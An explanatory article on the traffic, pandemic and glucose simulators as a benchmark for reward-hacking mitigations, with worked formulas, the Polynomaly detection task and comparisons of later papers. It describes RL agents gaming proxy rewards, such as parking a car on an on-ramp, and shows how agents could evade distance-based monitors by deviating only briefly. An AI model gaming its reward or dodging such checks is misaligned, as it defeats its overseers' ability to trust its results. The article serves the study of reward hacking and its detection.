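# The traffic, pandemic and glucose environments as a benchmark for reward-hacking mitigations

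## What are the three environments, and how do they expose reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. A designer writes the rule for calculating this reward, known as the proxy reward, and the rule seldom covers everything the designer cares about. The true reward is the score the designer cares about. Reward hacking happens when an agent gains proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward.

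In most applications the true reward exists only as somebody's intentions, so the damage from reward hacking can't be measured against it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, avoided this problem by taking existing simulators and writing two rewards for each task, a flawed proxy for training and another that they treated as the true reward. Three of the simulators, which model road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic and a diabetic patient's blood glucose, have since become a shared benchmark for reward-hacking mitigations. The suite consists of these three simulators and their proxy-true pairs. Each pair is a proxy and the true reward it stands in for, and one simulator can have several pairs.

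### Policies, returns and occupancy

At every step, an automated car on a highway on-ramp is in some state $s$ (its position and speed, and those of its neighbours) and takes an action $a$ (how hard to accelerate or brake). A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives each action a probability in each state. The probabilities in one state are the policy's action distribution. For example, when a gap opens beside the ramp, a sensible policy puts most of its probability on speeding up. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, from the car's arrival on the ramp to the end of the simulation.

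The return is the reward a policy collects on average over a run, with later rewards counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. All three simulators use 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Multiplying the discounted sum by $(1-\gamma)$ makes it a weighted average of the reward per step. A policy has a separate return under each reward, so the ramp car's policy can do well on average speed (a proxy) and badly on commute time (the true reward).

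Many mitigations also need a reference policy, one that people accept as safe even though it is not the best possible. In traffic, this can be a policy that imitates ordinary human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one to copy data they generated from a standard model of human drivers.

The last concept is the occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each pair of state and action:

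$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s \wedge a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. For the ramp car, the occupancy measure gives the shares of time the car spends waiting with the brakes on, merging, and cruising on the highway, which add up to 1. A simpler version leaves out the action and gives only the share of time in each state.

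Return and occupancy fit together neatly. The reward at step $t$ equals $\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s \wedge a_t=a\}\,R(s,a)$, because only one term of that sum is switched on. Put this into the formula for the return, move the fixed numbers $R(s,a)$ outside the expectation, and what remains next to each of them is exactly $\mu_\pi(s,a)$:

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The return is the expected reward when states and actions are drawn from the occupancy measure. For example, suppose the reward is −1 for every step on the ramp and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A car that merges after ten steps has a ramp occupancy of $1-0.99^{10}$, about 0.096, so its return is about −0.096. If it never merges, its ramp occupancy is 1 and its return is −1. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same return under any reward that depends only on the state and action.

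### The three simulators

**Traffic.** The traffic environment runs on Flow, a framework that Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017), in *Flow*, built on top of SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves every vehicle individually. They designed it for "mixed autonomy", meaning roads where a few automated cars share the lanes with human drivers. The human-like cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for acceleration that transport researchers commonly use:

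$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(H/h)^{2}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $h$ is the gap to the car ahead, and $H$ is the driver's desired gap, which depends on the car's speed and on its speed relative to the car ahead. The constants $a$ and $\delta$ set how quickly the driver accelerates. On an empty road, the last term vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows and the car brakes. Typical values in Wu and colleagues' table include a desired speed of 30 metres per second and a following time of one second.

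The learned policy controls only the automated cars. For each one, it receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets that car's acceleration at each simulation step. Pan and colleagues used two road layouts. In one, an on-ramp joins a straight highway. In the other, one to four automated cars and 10 to 20 cars that drive like humans pass through a bottleneck where four lanes become two and then one. Their traffic test runs last 270 steps.

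The **pandemic** environment uses the epidemic simulator from *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020). It simulates individual people moving hour by hour between homes, offices, schools and shops, with a default of 1,000 people and ten hospital beds. Each person passes through a version of the SEIR model (susceptible, exposed, infected, recovered). Each contact $k$ with an infectious person has a transmission probability $a^k$, so the chance of catching the virus in a day is $1-\prod_k(1-a^k)$. At the simulator's average transmission probability of 0.03, five such contacts in a day give a risk of about 14%. Pan and colleagues drew the population and infection settings from data on Austin, Texas.

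The agent is the government. Once a day it receives test results, which are noisy and cover only part of the population, so the epidemic it sees is smaller and later than the real one. It then raises, lowers or keeps the current stage of regulation. Kompella and colleagues defined the five stages like this:

| Stage | Personal rules | Cut in contact rates | Largest gathering (high-risk people) | Closed |
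|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no limit | nothing |
| 1 | stay home if sick, better hygiene | none | 50 (25) | nothing |
| 2 | as stage 1, plus masks | 30% | 25 (10) | schools, hair salons |
| 3 | as stage 2 | 50% | no gatherings | schools, hair salons |
| 4 | as stage 2 | 70% | no gatherings | schools, hair salons, offices, retail stores |

**Glucose.** People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin and have to dose themselves. Too little insulin causes chronic damage from high blood glucose, and too much can lead to coma or death. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) extended a patient simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. The extended version has 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents, ten adults) who eat meals of random size at partly random times. The agent is not told about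 the meals. Every five minutes, or 288 times a day, it receives the last four hours of insulin doses and noisy glucose readings, 48 of each, and chooses how much insulin to give.

Fox and colleagues used a reward that was never positive, so an agent could avoid further negative reward by pushing the patient's glucose to a dangerous extreme, which ends the episode. To prevent this reward hack, they added a penalty of 100,000 for any run that ended that way.

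### The blocked on-ramp

The best-known exploit in the suite comes from the merge layout. The designer wants short commutes, and the proxy rewards high average speed across all vehicles. This looks harmless because faster traffic normally shortens commutes.

Pan and colleagues found that small policy networks merge the automated car onto the highway as intended, and the cars already there slow down slightly to let it in. Larger networks stop the automated car on the ramp and keep it there, which also blocks any cars behind it. The highway traffic no longer has to brake for merging cars, and because there are far more cars on the highway than on the ramp, the overall average speed goes up.

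In an invented example, 20 cars are on a 600-metre stretch of highway and two are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, the highway cars average 24 metres per second and the ramp cars 20, so the mean speed is 23.6 and the mean commute is about 25 seconds. If the ramp cars stop for good, the highway cars average 30 and the mean speed rises to 27.3. But after five minutes the two stopped cars have pushed the mean commute above 45 seconds, and it keeps rising for as long as they sit there. The exploit works because a stopped car adds at worst a zero to the average speed, while its commute time can grow without limit.

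The agent's policy is better than merging by the only standard it was given, so this is not a malfunction. That standard was reasonable for the traffic its designer had in mind because, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp.

### The early lockdown

In the pandemic simulator, the true reward balances public health, economic health and political cost. The proxy is a weighted sum of infections and the severity of the restrictions, and leaves out political cost. This omission is realistic, since the reward that Kompella and colleagues wrote in 2020 had much the same two terms, hospital overload and the stage of regulation, plus a small penalty for changing stage often.

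An agent with a large network learns to tighten restrictions sooner than one with a small network. Acting early keeps the outbreak small, which lowers both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction over the run, so the agent scores very well on the proxy. Pan and colleagues count this as reward hacking because imposing heavy restrictions while the public signs of infection are still low may cause unrest.

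The early lockdown is a much more debatable exploit than the blocked ramp, which nobody would defend. Many people would support a government that locked down early and ended up with fewer patients and fewer restrictions. Whether the lockdown is a hack depends entirely on how much weight the researchers gave political cost in the true reward.

### Nine proxies, five failures

In 2022, Pan and colleagues also used a fourth environment that later researchers did not keep, the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies. They wrote nine proxies across the four environments and sorted them by the kind of mistake the designer makes.

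In a misweighting, the reward includes the right terms but weights them wrongly. For example, a traffic reward might count both commute time and acceleration, a proxy for carbon emissions, but give acceleration too little weight. In an ontological error, the reward uses the wrong quantity to measure a concept, such as speed instead of commute time. In a scope error, the reward is measured over too small an area or too short a period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto side streets.

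| Environment | Proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too little weight on acceleration | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | too little weight on lane changes | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed replaces commute time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | too little weight on health | misweighting | no | no |
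| Pandemic | political cost left out | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | ontological | no | no |
| Glucose | health risk replaces cost of treatment | ontological | yes | no |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward as the networks grew. Three of the four ontological errors did harm and only one of the four misweightings did, which is suggestive, though nine cases are too few to carry a rule. Traffic supplies three of the five failures. Riverraid supplies none, and the later comparisons of remedies leave it out. Its penalty for shooting even helped: larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised the game score that served as the true reward. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could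 stay alive without firing a shot.)

The last column records what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They trained policies on the same proxy with networks of different width and depth, varying the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment. In four cases, once the network passed a certain size, the proxy reward jumped, the true reward dropped sharply, and the policy's behaviour changed qualitatively, as when a car parks instead of merging. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have given little warning of this, so Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task, Polynomaly, alongside the environments.

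Size is a rough stand-in for capability, as they acknowledge, so they varied other things as a check. In traffic, they rounded the agent's chosen accelerations to a coarser or finer grid. With the finer grid, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More testing in the pandemic simulator, which gives the agent a clearer view of the outbreak, had a similar but weaker effect. In Riverraid, they trained for longer on a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, and the true reward improved at first, then fell. Yet the table has a "no" for the same kind of error, which suggests that its "no" entries mean only that larger networks did not produce the failure.

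Pan and colleagues took policies from early and late in training, ran each 30 times, and computed the correlation between proxy and true reward across the runs. Agents hacked the reward even though the correlation was strongly positive in most cases, if somewhat less so late in training. The one pair with a negative correlation was the suite's most famous example, in which speed replaces commute time on the merge layout.

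### Training on one reward, grading on the other

Pan and colleagues followed the same protocol for every pair. They trained the agent on the proxy reward alone, then scored the finished policy on the true reward. A mitigation changes only the training stage, where it may alter the reward or keep the policy near a reference policy.

The true reward lets researchers compare remedies. The proxy reward cannot rank them, because a policy that blocks the ramp gets an excellent proxy score, and a remedy that works will often lower that score. Watching the simulations would reveal the blocked ramp, but it would hardly settle which of two merging policies is better or whether a given lockdown came too soon. The true reward scores each of these. Since it plays no part in training, a remedy cannot score well just by being fitted to it.

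Having a true reward also makes it possible to compute scores for comparison, which are needed because the reward has no natural units. Laidlaw and colleagues report three for each simulator: the score of an agent trained on the proxy with no remedy, the score of the reference policy, and the score of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A designer could train that last agent only in a simulator, but its score gives a rough ceiling. A remedy that scores below the reference policy has failed, because the designer would have done better to keep using that policy. If the remedy scores higher, training on the flawed proxy has produced a real improvement.

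The true reward is meant only for grading, but it still influences some of the reported results. Laidlaw and colleagues trained with a range of penalty strengths and reported the result for the best one. A designer without the true reward could not have picked it that way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that learns from judgements about which of two trajectories is better. In the paper's experiments, a formula generates those judgements in place of human judges, so information about the true reward reaches the method indirectly. This is a fair imitation of asking people for feedback, but training with a penalty towards a reference policy does not use that information.

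## Can a detector flag a policy that exploits its proxy?

Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task, Polynomaly, for a designer who has a policy with an excellent proxy score but no true reward to grade it with. A detector must identify the exploiting policies from their behaviour alone. Pan and colleagues published the task with three simple baseline detectors.

### How Polynomaly works

Pan and colleagues trained policy networks of many sizes on a flawed proxy. One of them then labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and dropped the ambiguous ones. A detector can be checked against the remaining labels.

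A detector receives one trusted policy (the reference policy) and one unknown policy. It can run the unknown policy in the simulator and compute what the trusted policy would have done in the same situations, but it has no access to the true reward or the labels. It outputs a suspicion score and flags the unknown policy if the score is above a threshold. The labels are revealed only after the detector has done this for every unknown policy in the set.

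There are five such sets, or subtasks. Four come from traffic and one from the pandemic simulator. Glucose has none.

| Subtask | Policies | Problematic | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Merge, scope | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Merge, ontological (the blocked ramp) | 23 | 7 | 16 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Pandemic, ontological (the early lockdown) | 13 | 6 | 7 |

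That makes 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. Dropping the ambiguous ones makes the task easier than real monitoring, where people most need help with borderline policies.

"Problematic" here means that the author judged the true reward too low, which is not quite the same as a more capable agent finding an exploit. For example, the merge misweighting subtask presumably uses the proxy with too little weight on acceleration. The true reward for that proxy did not fall as networks grew, but the author still labelled seven of the subtask's ten policies problematic.

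### Measuring the distance between two policies

All three detectors are based on the idea that a policy is suspicious if it acts very differently from the trusted one. They run the unknown policy and, at each of the states $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_T$ along the way, compare its action distribution $q$ with the distribution $p$ that the trusted policy would have had in the same state.

One way to compare them is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, which becomes infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to something that $p$ allows. Jensen-Shannon avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

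$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The other is the Hellinger distance,

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_a\Big(\sqrt{p(a)}-\sqrt{q(a)}\Big)^2},$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have no action in common. In traffic, where accelerations are continuous, integrals replace the sums. As an example, suppose there are two actions, and the trusted policy gives them 90% and 10% while the unknown policy gives them 50% each. The Hellinger distance is then about 0.32.

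This produces one distance $d_t$ per state, and the detector has to boil the whole list down to one number. Pan and colleagues tried the mean and the range:

$$\text{mean}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t,\qquad \text{range}=\max_t d_t-\min_t d_t.$$

The choice between the mean and the range can change which policy gets flagged. Suppose a policy matches the trusted one on 99 steps out of 100 and is at a distance of 0.9 from it on the last. Its range is 0.9, but its mean is only 0.009, which is too small to notice. A policy that stays at a distance of 0.5 on every step has a mean of 0.5 but a range of zero, so a detector using the range would miss it.

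The three published detectors are mean Jensen-Shannon, mean Hellinger and range Hellinger.

### What the detectors scored

Pan and colleagues graded the detectors with two standard measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks the policies without a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one problematic and one acceptable policy, in which the problematic policy has the higher suspicion score, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give about 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

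F-1 grades the verdicts at a particular threshold. It combines precision, the share of flagged policies that really are problematic, with recall, the share of problematic policies that the detector flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times(\text{problematic policies flagged})}{(\text{policies flagged})+(\text{problematic policies})}.$$

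The reported figure is the maximum F-1, which is the F-1 at the best threshold. Finding that threshold requires the labels, so the detector will probably have a lower F-1 on new policies.

These are the AUROC scores:

| Subtask | Pairs | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 21 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 63 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
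| Merge, ontological | 112 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 27 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, ontological | 42 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector is best on every subtask, and each scores below 60% on at least one. The two mean-based detectors do better on three of the traffic subtasks. The range-based detector does better on the blocked ramp and much better on the pandemic, where mean Jensen-Shannon ranks the policies slightly worse than chance.

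A plausible explanation for the pandemic result, which Pan and colleagues did not test, is that an early lockdown takes only a few unusual decisions at the start of the outbreak. After that, the exploiting policy may act much like the trusted one, so averaging over the whole run would obscure the difference.

A detector that flags every policy provides a baseline for F-1. Its recall is perfect, and its precision is the share of problematic policies in the set. On the merge misweighting subtask, where 7 of the 10 policies are problematic, its F-1 is $2\times7/(10+7)=0.824$. Because some threshold always flags everything, the maximum F-1 should never fall below this number. The middle column below is calculated from the published counts.

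| Subtask | F-1 from flagging every policy | Maximum F-1, mean Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merge, scope | 0.720 | 0.818 |
| Merge, ontological | 0.467 | 0.583 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 0.857 | 0.900 |
| Pandemic, ontological | 0.632 | 0.706 |

On merge misweighting, all three detectors score 0.824, the same as flagging all ten policies. Range Hellinger also does no better than flagging every policy on merge scope (0.720) and the bottleneck (0.857). It clearly beats that baseline only on the pandemic, where it scores 0.923 against 0.632. Mean Hellinger scores 0.750 on the pandemic and matches mean Jensen-Shannon on merge scope and the bottleneck.

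A detector can get an F-1 above 0.8 without telling good policies from bad ones, because most of the policies in the set are bad.

The F-1 of 0.824 for merge misweighting is lower than the best F-1 its AUROC implies. An AUROC of 81.0% means that 17 of the 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy are in the right order and four are not. If the least suspicious policy is acceptable, flagging the other nine gives an F-1 of 14/16, or 0.875. If it is problematic, it accounts for three of the four wrong pairs. With only one other wrong pair, the seven most suspicious policies must include six problematic ones, and flagging those seven gives 12/14, or 0.857. Perhaps Pan and colleagues tried only a few thresholds, or one of the figures is off. The discrepancy changes little, but it is a reason not to rely on the third digit.

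### How much so few policies can show

The pandemic AUROC is computed from six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which make 42 pairs. The 88.1% means that 37 pairs were ranked correctly, and the 45.2% means that 19 were. Random scores would rank 21 correctly on average, so 19 is too close to chance to show that mean Jensen-Shannon tends to rank acceptable policies as more suspicious than problematic ones.

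The 42 pairs are not independent evidence, because each policy appears in many of them. Moving one problematic policy from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes seven pairs and lowers the AUROC by almost 17 points. The errors in the range Hellinger ranking can be worked out from its F-1 of 0.923, or 12/13, which requires flagging seven policies and catching all six problematic ones. The five wrong pairs therefore all involve the same acceptable policy, which was ranked as more suspicious than five of the six problematic ones. If that policy had been dropped as ambiguous, the detector would have scored 100%.

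If the scores were pure noise, the six problematic policies would be equally likely to land on any six of the 13 ranks. Of the 1,716 possible sets of ranks, 19 give at least 37 correct pairs out of 42, so the chance of a result this good is 1.1%. That would be fairly convincing for a single result chosen in advance, but this is the most striking of 15 results (three detectors on five subtasks). Fifteen independent results from pure noise would include one this unlikely about 15% of the time. The three detectors are closely related, which lowers that figure somewhat, but not enough to justify recommending range Hellinger for epidemics.

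The bottleneck is shakier still. It has three acceptable policies, and each of them appears in a third of all the pairs.

All the policies in a subtask come from the same proxy, and most differ mainly in network size, so several of the problematic ones may have learned the same exploit. If nine policies all exploit one flaw in the same way, testing a detector on them shows more about how it handles that exploit than about how it handles exploits in general, and further calculation can't remove that limit. Polynomaly is too small to show that a detector is reliable, though it can reveal an unreliable one.

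### Why action distances can miss an exploit

The blocked ramp is the most obvious exploit in the suite, and a person watching the simulation would spot it in seconds. But mean Jensen-Shannon gets only 59 of its 112 pairs right.

Part of the answer is that distances between action distributions don't measure consequences. Laidlaw and colleagues later made this point more generally. A small shift in the action probabilities at one state can lead to disaster, while a large shift may not change the outcome.

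An invented example shows how small the shift can be. Suppose that at each step the trusted policy has a 0.01% chance of some irreversible mistake, and an unknown policy has a 1% chance. The Hellinger distance between them is about 0.06 at every step, close to the bottom of the scale, so its mean over a run is also about 0.06 and its range is zero. Over the 270 steps of a traffic run, however, the trusted policy has about a 3% chance of making the mistake, and the unknown policy has about a 93% chance.

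The opposite error is just as easy to produce. When a car is already stopped with its brakes on, braking gently and braking hard have the same result, but a detector would still count the difference at each step.

Another weakness is that the detector compares the two policies only in states the unknown policy reaches. Once an exploiting policy has parked the car on a ramp, the detector compares its actions with what the trusted policy would do after minutes parked there. If the trusted policy has rarely or never been in that situation, its actions may be close to arbitrary, which makes it a poor reference in the states where the exploit is happening. Laidlaw and colleagues note that policies learned from human data may take unusual actions in states outside that data. They propose comparing how much time the two policies spend in each state, which would detect the parked car directly.

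Even a perfect measure of how much a policy differs from the trusted one would not show whether the difference is harmful. A policy that merges more smoothly than the trusted one also differs from it, and the purpose of training is to find such a policy. The exploratory study *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* trained a small language model to play the word-guessing game Wordle. It ran into the same problem when it tried to tell from the logs of a faithful policy whether a new policy was exploiting its reward or had merely changed.

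The method reweights the logged games by how likely the new policy would be to make the same guesses. If the new policy rarely does what the old one did, almost no logged game remains usable. The effective sample size, which measures how much usable data is left, fell to 0.00 for every exploiting policy that the author evaluated this way. But it was only 0.03 for the best honest improvement, which is also below the author's threshold for a reliable estimate. The author then compared the exploiting policies with a harmless one whose weights varied just as much, and none of six diagnostics passed the test for being specific to exploitation.

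A simpler measure, the share of guesses that the faithful policy would almost never have made, did separate the groups. It was at most 5% for harmless policies, 12% for one that was bad but didn't exploit the proxy, and 15% to 16% for those that did. It is not presented as a detector because nobody has yet built the policies that might break the pattern, such as an exploiting policy that sticks to guesses the faithful policy might make.

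This result comes from one training seed of one small model, and the exploiting policies were trained to imitate a scripted cheat because seven attempts to make exploitation emerge in training had failed. We therefore can't draw firm conclusions about traffic or epidemics from it. Still, a detector that flags any policy that changes a lot will reject improvements along with exploits, and Polynomaly's acceptable policies are only a weak test of whether a detector makes this mistake.

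### Training against a detector

Pan and colleagues also warned against feeding a detector's score into training, because the agent will then optimise against the detector as well and the score will become another proxy.

The formulas above show how this could happen. An agent penalised for a high mean distance can copy the trusted policy almost everywhere and depart from it only in the few steps where doing so increases reward most. An agent penalised for the range can keep a constant, moderate distance. In both cases, the agent can still exploit the proxy. Training that penalises distance from a reference policy has the same problem, because the penalty acts as a detector that is on from the start.

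One response is to train the detector against an agent that tries to evade it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) does this for language models, where the proxy is usually a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. A "Hacker" model learns to write responses that earn high reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and an "Auditor" learns to tell these from genuinely good responses.

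The Hacker's output is hard to label because some of its highly rewarded responses are good. The method treats a response as suspect only if it earns more reward than the response people preferred. The gain must also come from a direction in the reward model's internal representations that does not match the usual difference between preferred and rejected responses.

The Auditor responds to the 2022 warning, but it can't be applied to the suite as it stands. It works on the reward model's internal representations, and the proxies in traffic, pandemic and glucose are hand-written formulas, which have none. An adversarial detector for these simulators would have to use the agent's behaviour instead. The hard part in either setting is that the agent can find exploits that nobody included in the detector's training.

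### Later detectors

No later paper appears to have evaluated a new detector on Polynomaly. Researchers have used the simulators themselves more often. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, uses all three to compare ways of training an agent.

The closest thing to a later detection result on the suite is a side experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, in the March 2024 version of their paper, then titled *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*. They wanted to explain why penalising one kind of distance from the reference policy worked better than penalising another. They split each training run into ten segments and recorded whether the agent was reward hacking in each one, meaning that it earned more proxy reward but less true reward than the reference policy. Then they computed how well reward hacking was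 predicted by the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions and by the KL divergence between their occupancy measures.

| Environment | AUROC, occupancy distance | AUROC, action distance |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Glucose | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Pandemic | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Occupancy does better in all three environments, narrowly in traffic and by a wide margin in glucose. It also does better in a small additional gridworld, 1.00 to 0.89.

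These numbers are not directly comparable with the Polynomaly scores, so they do not show that detection has gone from poor to nearly solved. For example, the traffic row uses the same proxy as the blocked-ramp subtask, and a plain action distance scores 0.98 on it. In Polynomaly, the mean action distances scored 52.7% and 55.4% on that proxy. The formulas differ a little, but a more likely reason for the gap is that the policies being sorted are so different.

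Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents under a wide range of penalty strengths, and the penalties acted on the same distances that they later used as predictors. An agent under a strong penalty stays near the reference policy and has little room to exploit the proxy. Under a negligible penalty, it can move far from the reference policy and exploit the proxy by parking the car. Using distance to identify exploitation in the resulting segments is comparatively easy, because varying the penalty changed both together. Polynomaly does not vary a penalty in this way, and its policies differ mainly in the size of their networks.

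The later numbers are based on far more data. The paper's appendix lists 14 penalty strengths for each of three penalties, with five random seeds each. If all of those runs went into the calculation, there were at least 2,100 segments per environment, compared with 13 pandemic policies in Polynomaly. However, neighbouring segments of one run are nearly the same policy, so the effective number is much smaller. The comparison between the two distances is more reliable than either score alone, because both were tested on the same segments. The obvious next test would be to run the occupancy distance on the original 74 policies.

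*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six detectors on 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and gridworlds, but not the traffic, pandemic or glucose simulators. Its labels are more reliable than Polynomaly's because three experts annotated 2,156 episodes and agreed closely. Against those labels, the combined detectors reached a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, which gives an F1 score of about 0.80.

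Two of the six, however, need the true reward. One checks whether the ratio of proxy to true reward differs from its normal value, and another raises an alarm when the correlation between the two rewards drops. Both are easy to compute in a simulator where the true reward is known. But a designer who could measure the true reward of a deployed agent would already know whether it was doing its job, and would hardly need a detector. A third looks for unusual sequences of three actions, which doesn't require the true reward, but again, unusual behaviour may be harmless or even better than normal behaviour.

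## What changed when later researchers reused the suite?

Laidlaw et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. both test reward-hacking mitigations on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, and both credit the benchmark to Pan et al. But the three papers use different sets of tasks, and even tasks with the same name may differ in their rewards, reference policy or training.

The table's 2022 column shows only the traffic and pandemic pairs that the later papers kept. "Imitates" means the researchers trained a network to predict what a driver, government or controller would do in each state, a method called behaviour cloning.

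| Environment | Pan and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (merge) | Proxy: average speed in place of commute time. True: commute time and acceleration. Reference: small trained network. PPO, 270 steps. | Proxy: average speed. True: commute time. Reference: imitates a model of human drivers. PPO. | Proxy: average speed. True: commute time. Reference: imitates a handful of runs by the same driver model. PPO, 300 steps. |
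| Pandemic | Proxy: infections and restrictions. True: the same plus political cost. Reference: small trained network. PPO, 200 steps. | Proxy: leaves out political cost. True: includes it. Reference: imitates government strategies. PPO. | Same rewards and same reference policy as Laidlaw. PPO, 192 steps. |
| Glucose | Proxy: health risk. True: cost of treatment. Reference: none. SAC. | Proxy: cost of insulin. True: health risk. Reference: imitates an insulin controller. PPO. | Proxy: cost of insulin and hospital visits. True: health risk. Reference: imitates a handful of runs by a controller. PPO, 5,760 steps. |
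| Riverraid | Two proxies, neither harmful. Reference: none. IMPALA. | not used | not used |
| Tomato gridworld | not used | Proxy: tomatoes that look watered. True: tomatoes watered. Reference: good policy with 10% random actions. PPO. | Same idea, new layout. Reference: policy trained with fewer tomatoes. PPO, 100 steps. |
| Language model | not used | Proxy: small reward model. True: large reward model. Reference: the model before reinforcement learning. PPO. | not used |

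PPO, SAC and IMPALA are training algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns from fresh runs of the current policy and limits how much each update can change it. SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns from stored older runs, and it rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. IMPALA collects experience from many copies of the environment at once.

The run lengths in the last column probably apply to the middle column too, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built on Laidlaw's code and state that they kept its configurations, except for the gridworld. A pandemic run lasts 192 simulated days, and a glucose run lasts 20 simulated days, or 5,760 five-minute steps.

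### From nine proxies to three

Both later papers keep one proxy per simulator. They drop Riverraid and its two proxies, the pandemic proxy with too little weight on health, and the traffic proxy with too little weight on acceleration. These four proxies were the only ones that did no harm in 2022. The papers also drop two harmful traffic proxies, the one with too little weight on lane changes and the one that measured speed only near the merge.

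The three reward pairs that later researchers reused are all ontological errors in the 2022 terminology, but only the pandemic pair is still described as it was originally. Pan and colleagues gave the true traffic reward two terms, commute time and acceleration. The later papers mention only commute time, though the acceleration term may still be in the code. They also swap the glucose rewards, using the original proxy as the true reward and the original true reward as the proxy.

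Even the pandemic exploit looks different. In 2022, the large network locked down early, which kept restrictions low on average. The exploiting policy that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe keeps restrictions high even when few people are infected, which is much more clearly a failure. Perhaps the change in networks and training settings led the agent to exploit the same omission in another way.

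The purpose of training on the bare proxy also changed. Pan and colleagues trained on each proxy to find out whether it did harm. Laidlaw and colleagues needed the harm to occur so that they could test remedies for it, and they tuned their training settings mainly to make sure that an agent without a remedy would optimise the proxy properly and hack the reward. This is a sensible way to prepare a test of remedies, but it means that the later papers can't be used to estimate how often a flawed proxy leads to reward hacking.

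### The glucose rewards changed places

Pan and colleagues trained the glucose agent on a medical measure of risk, computed from the patient's blood glucose. They graded it on the expected cost of treatment, from the point of view of a patient who can't afford the safest care. This cost included emergency visits for dangerously low blood glucose, at $1,350 each, and insulin, at $0.32 a unit. Larger networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones, but they used more insulin and their total cost was higher.

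At those prices, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin, more than three months' supply for a patient who uses 40 units a day. For the larger network's treatment to cost more, it must have prevented very few visits relative to the extra insulin it gave.

In both later papers, the agent trains on a proxy that favours low cost, and the researchers grade it on the patient's health. The agent therefore exploits the proxy by saving money while harming the patient's health, whereas the 2022 agent kept the patient safer but incurred high costs.

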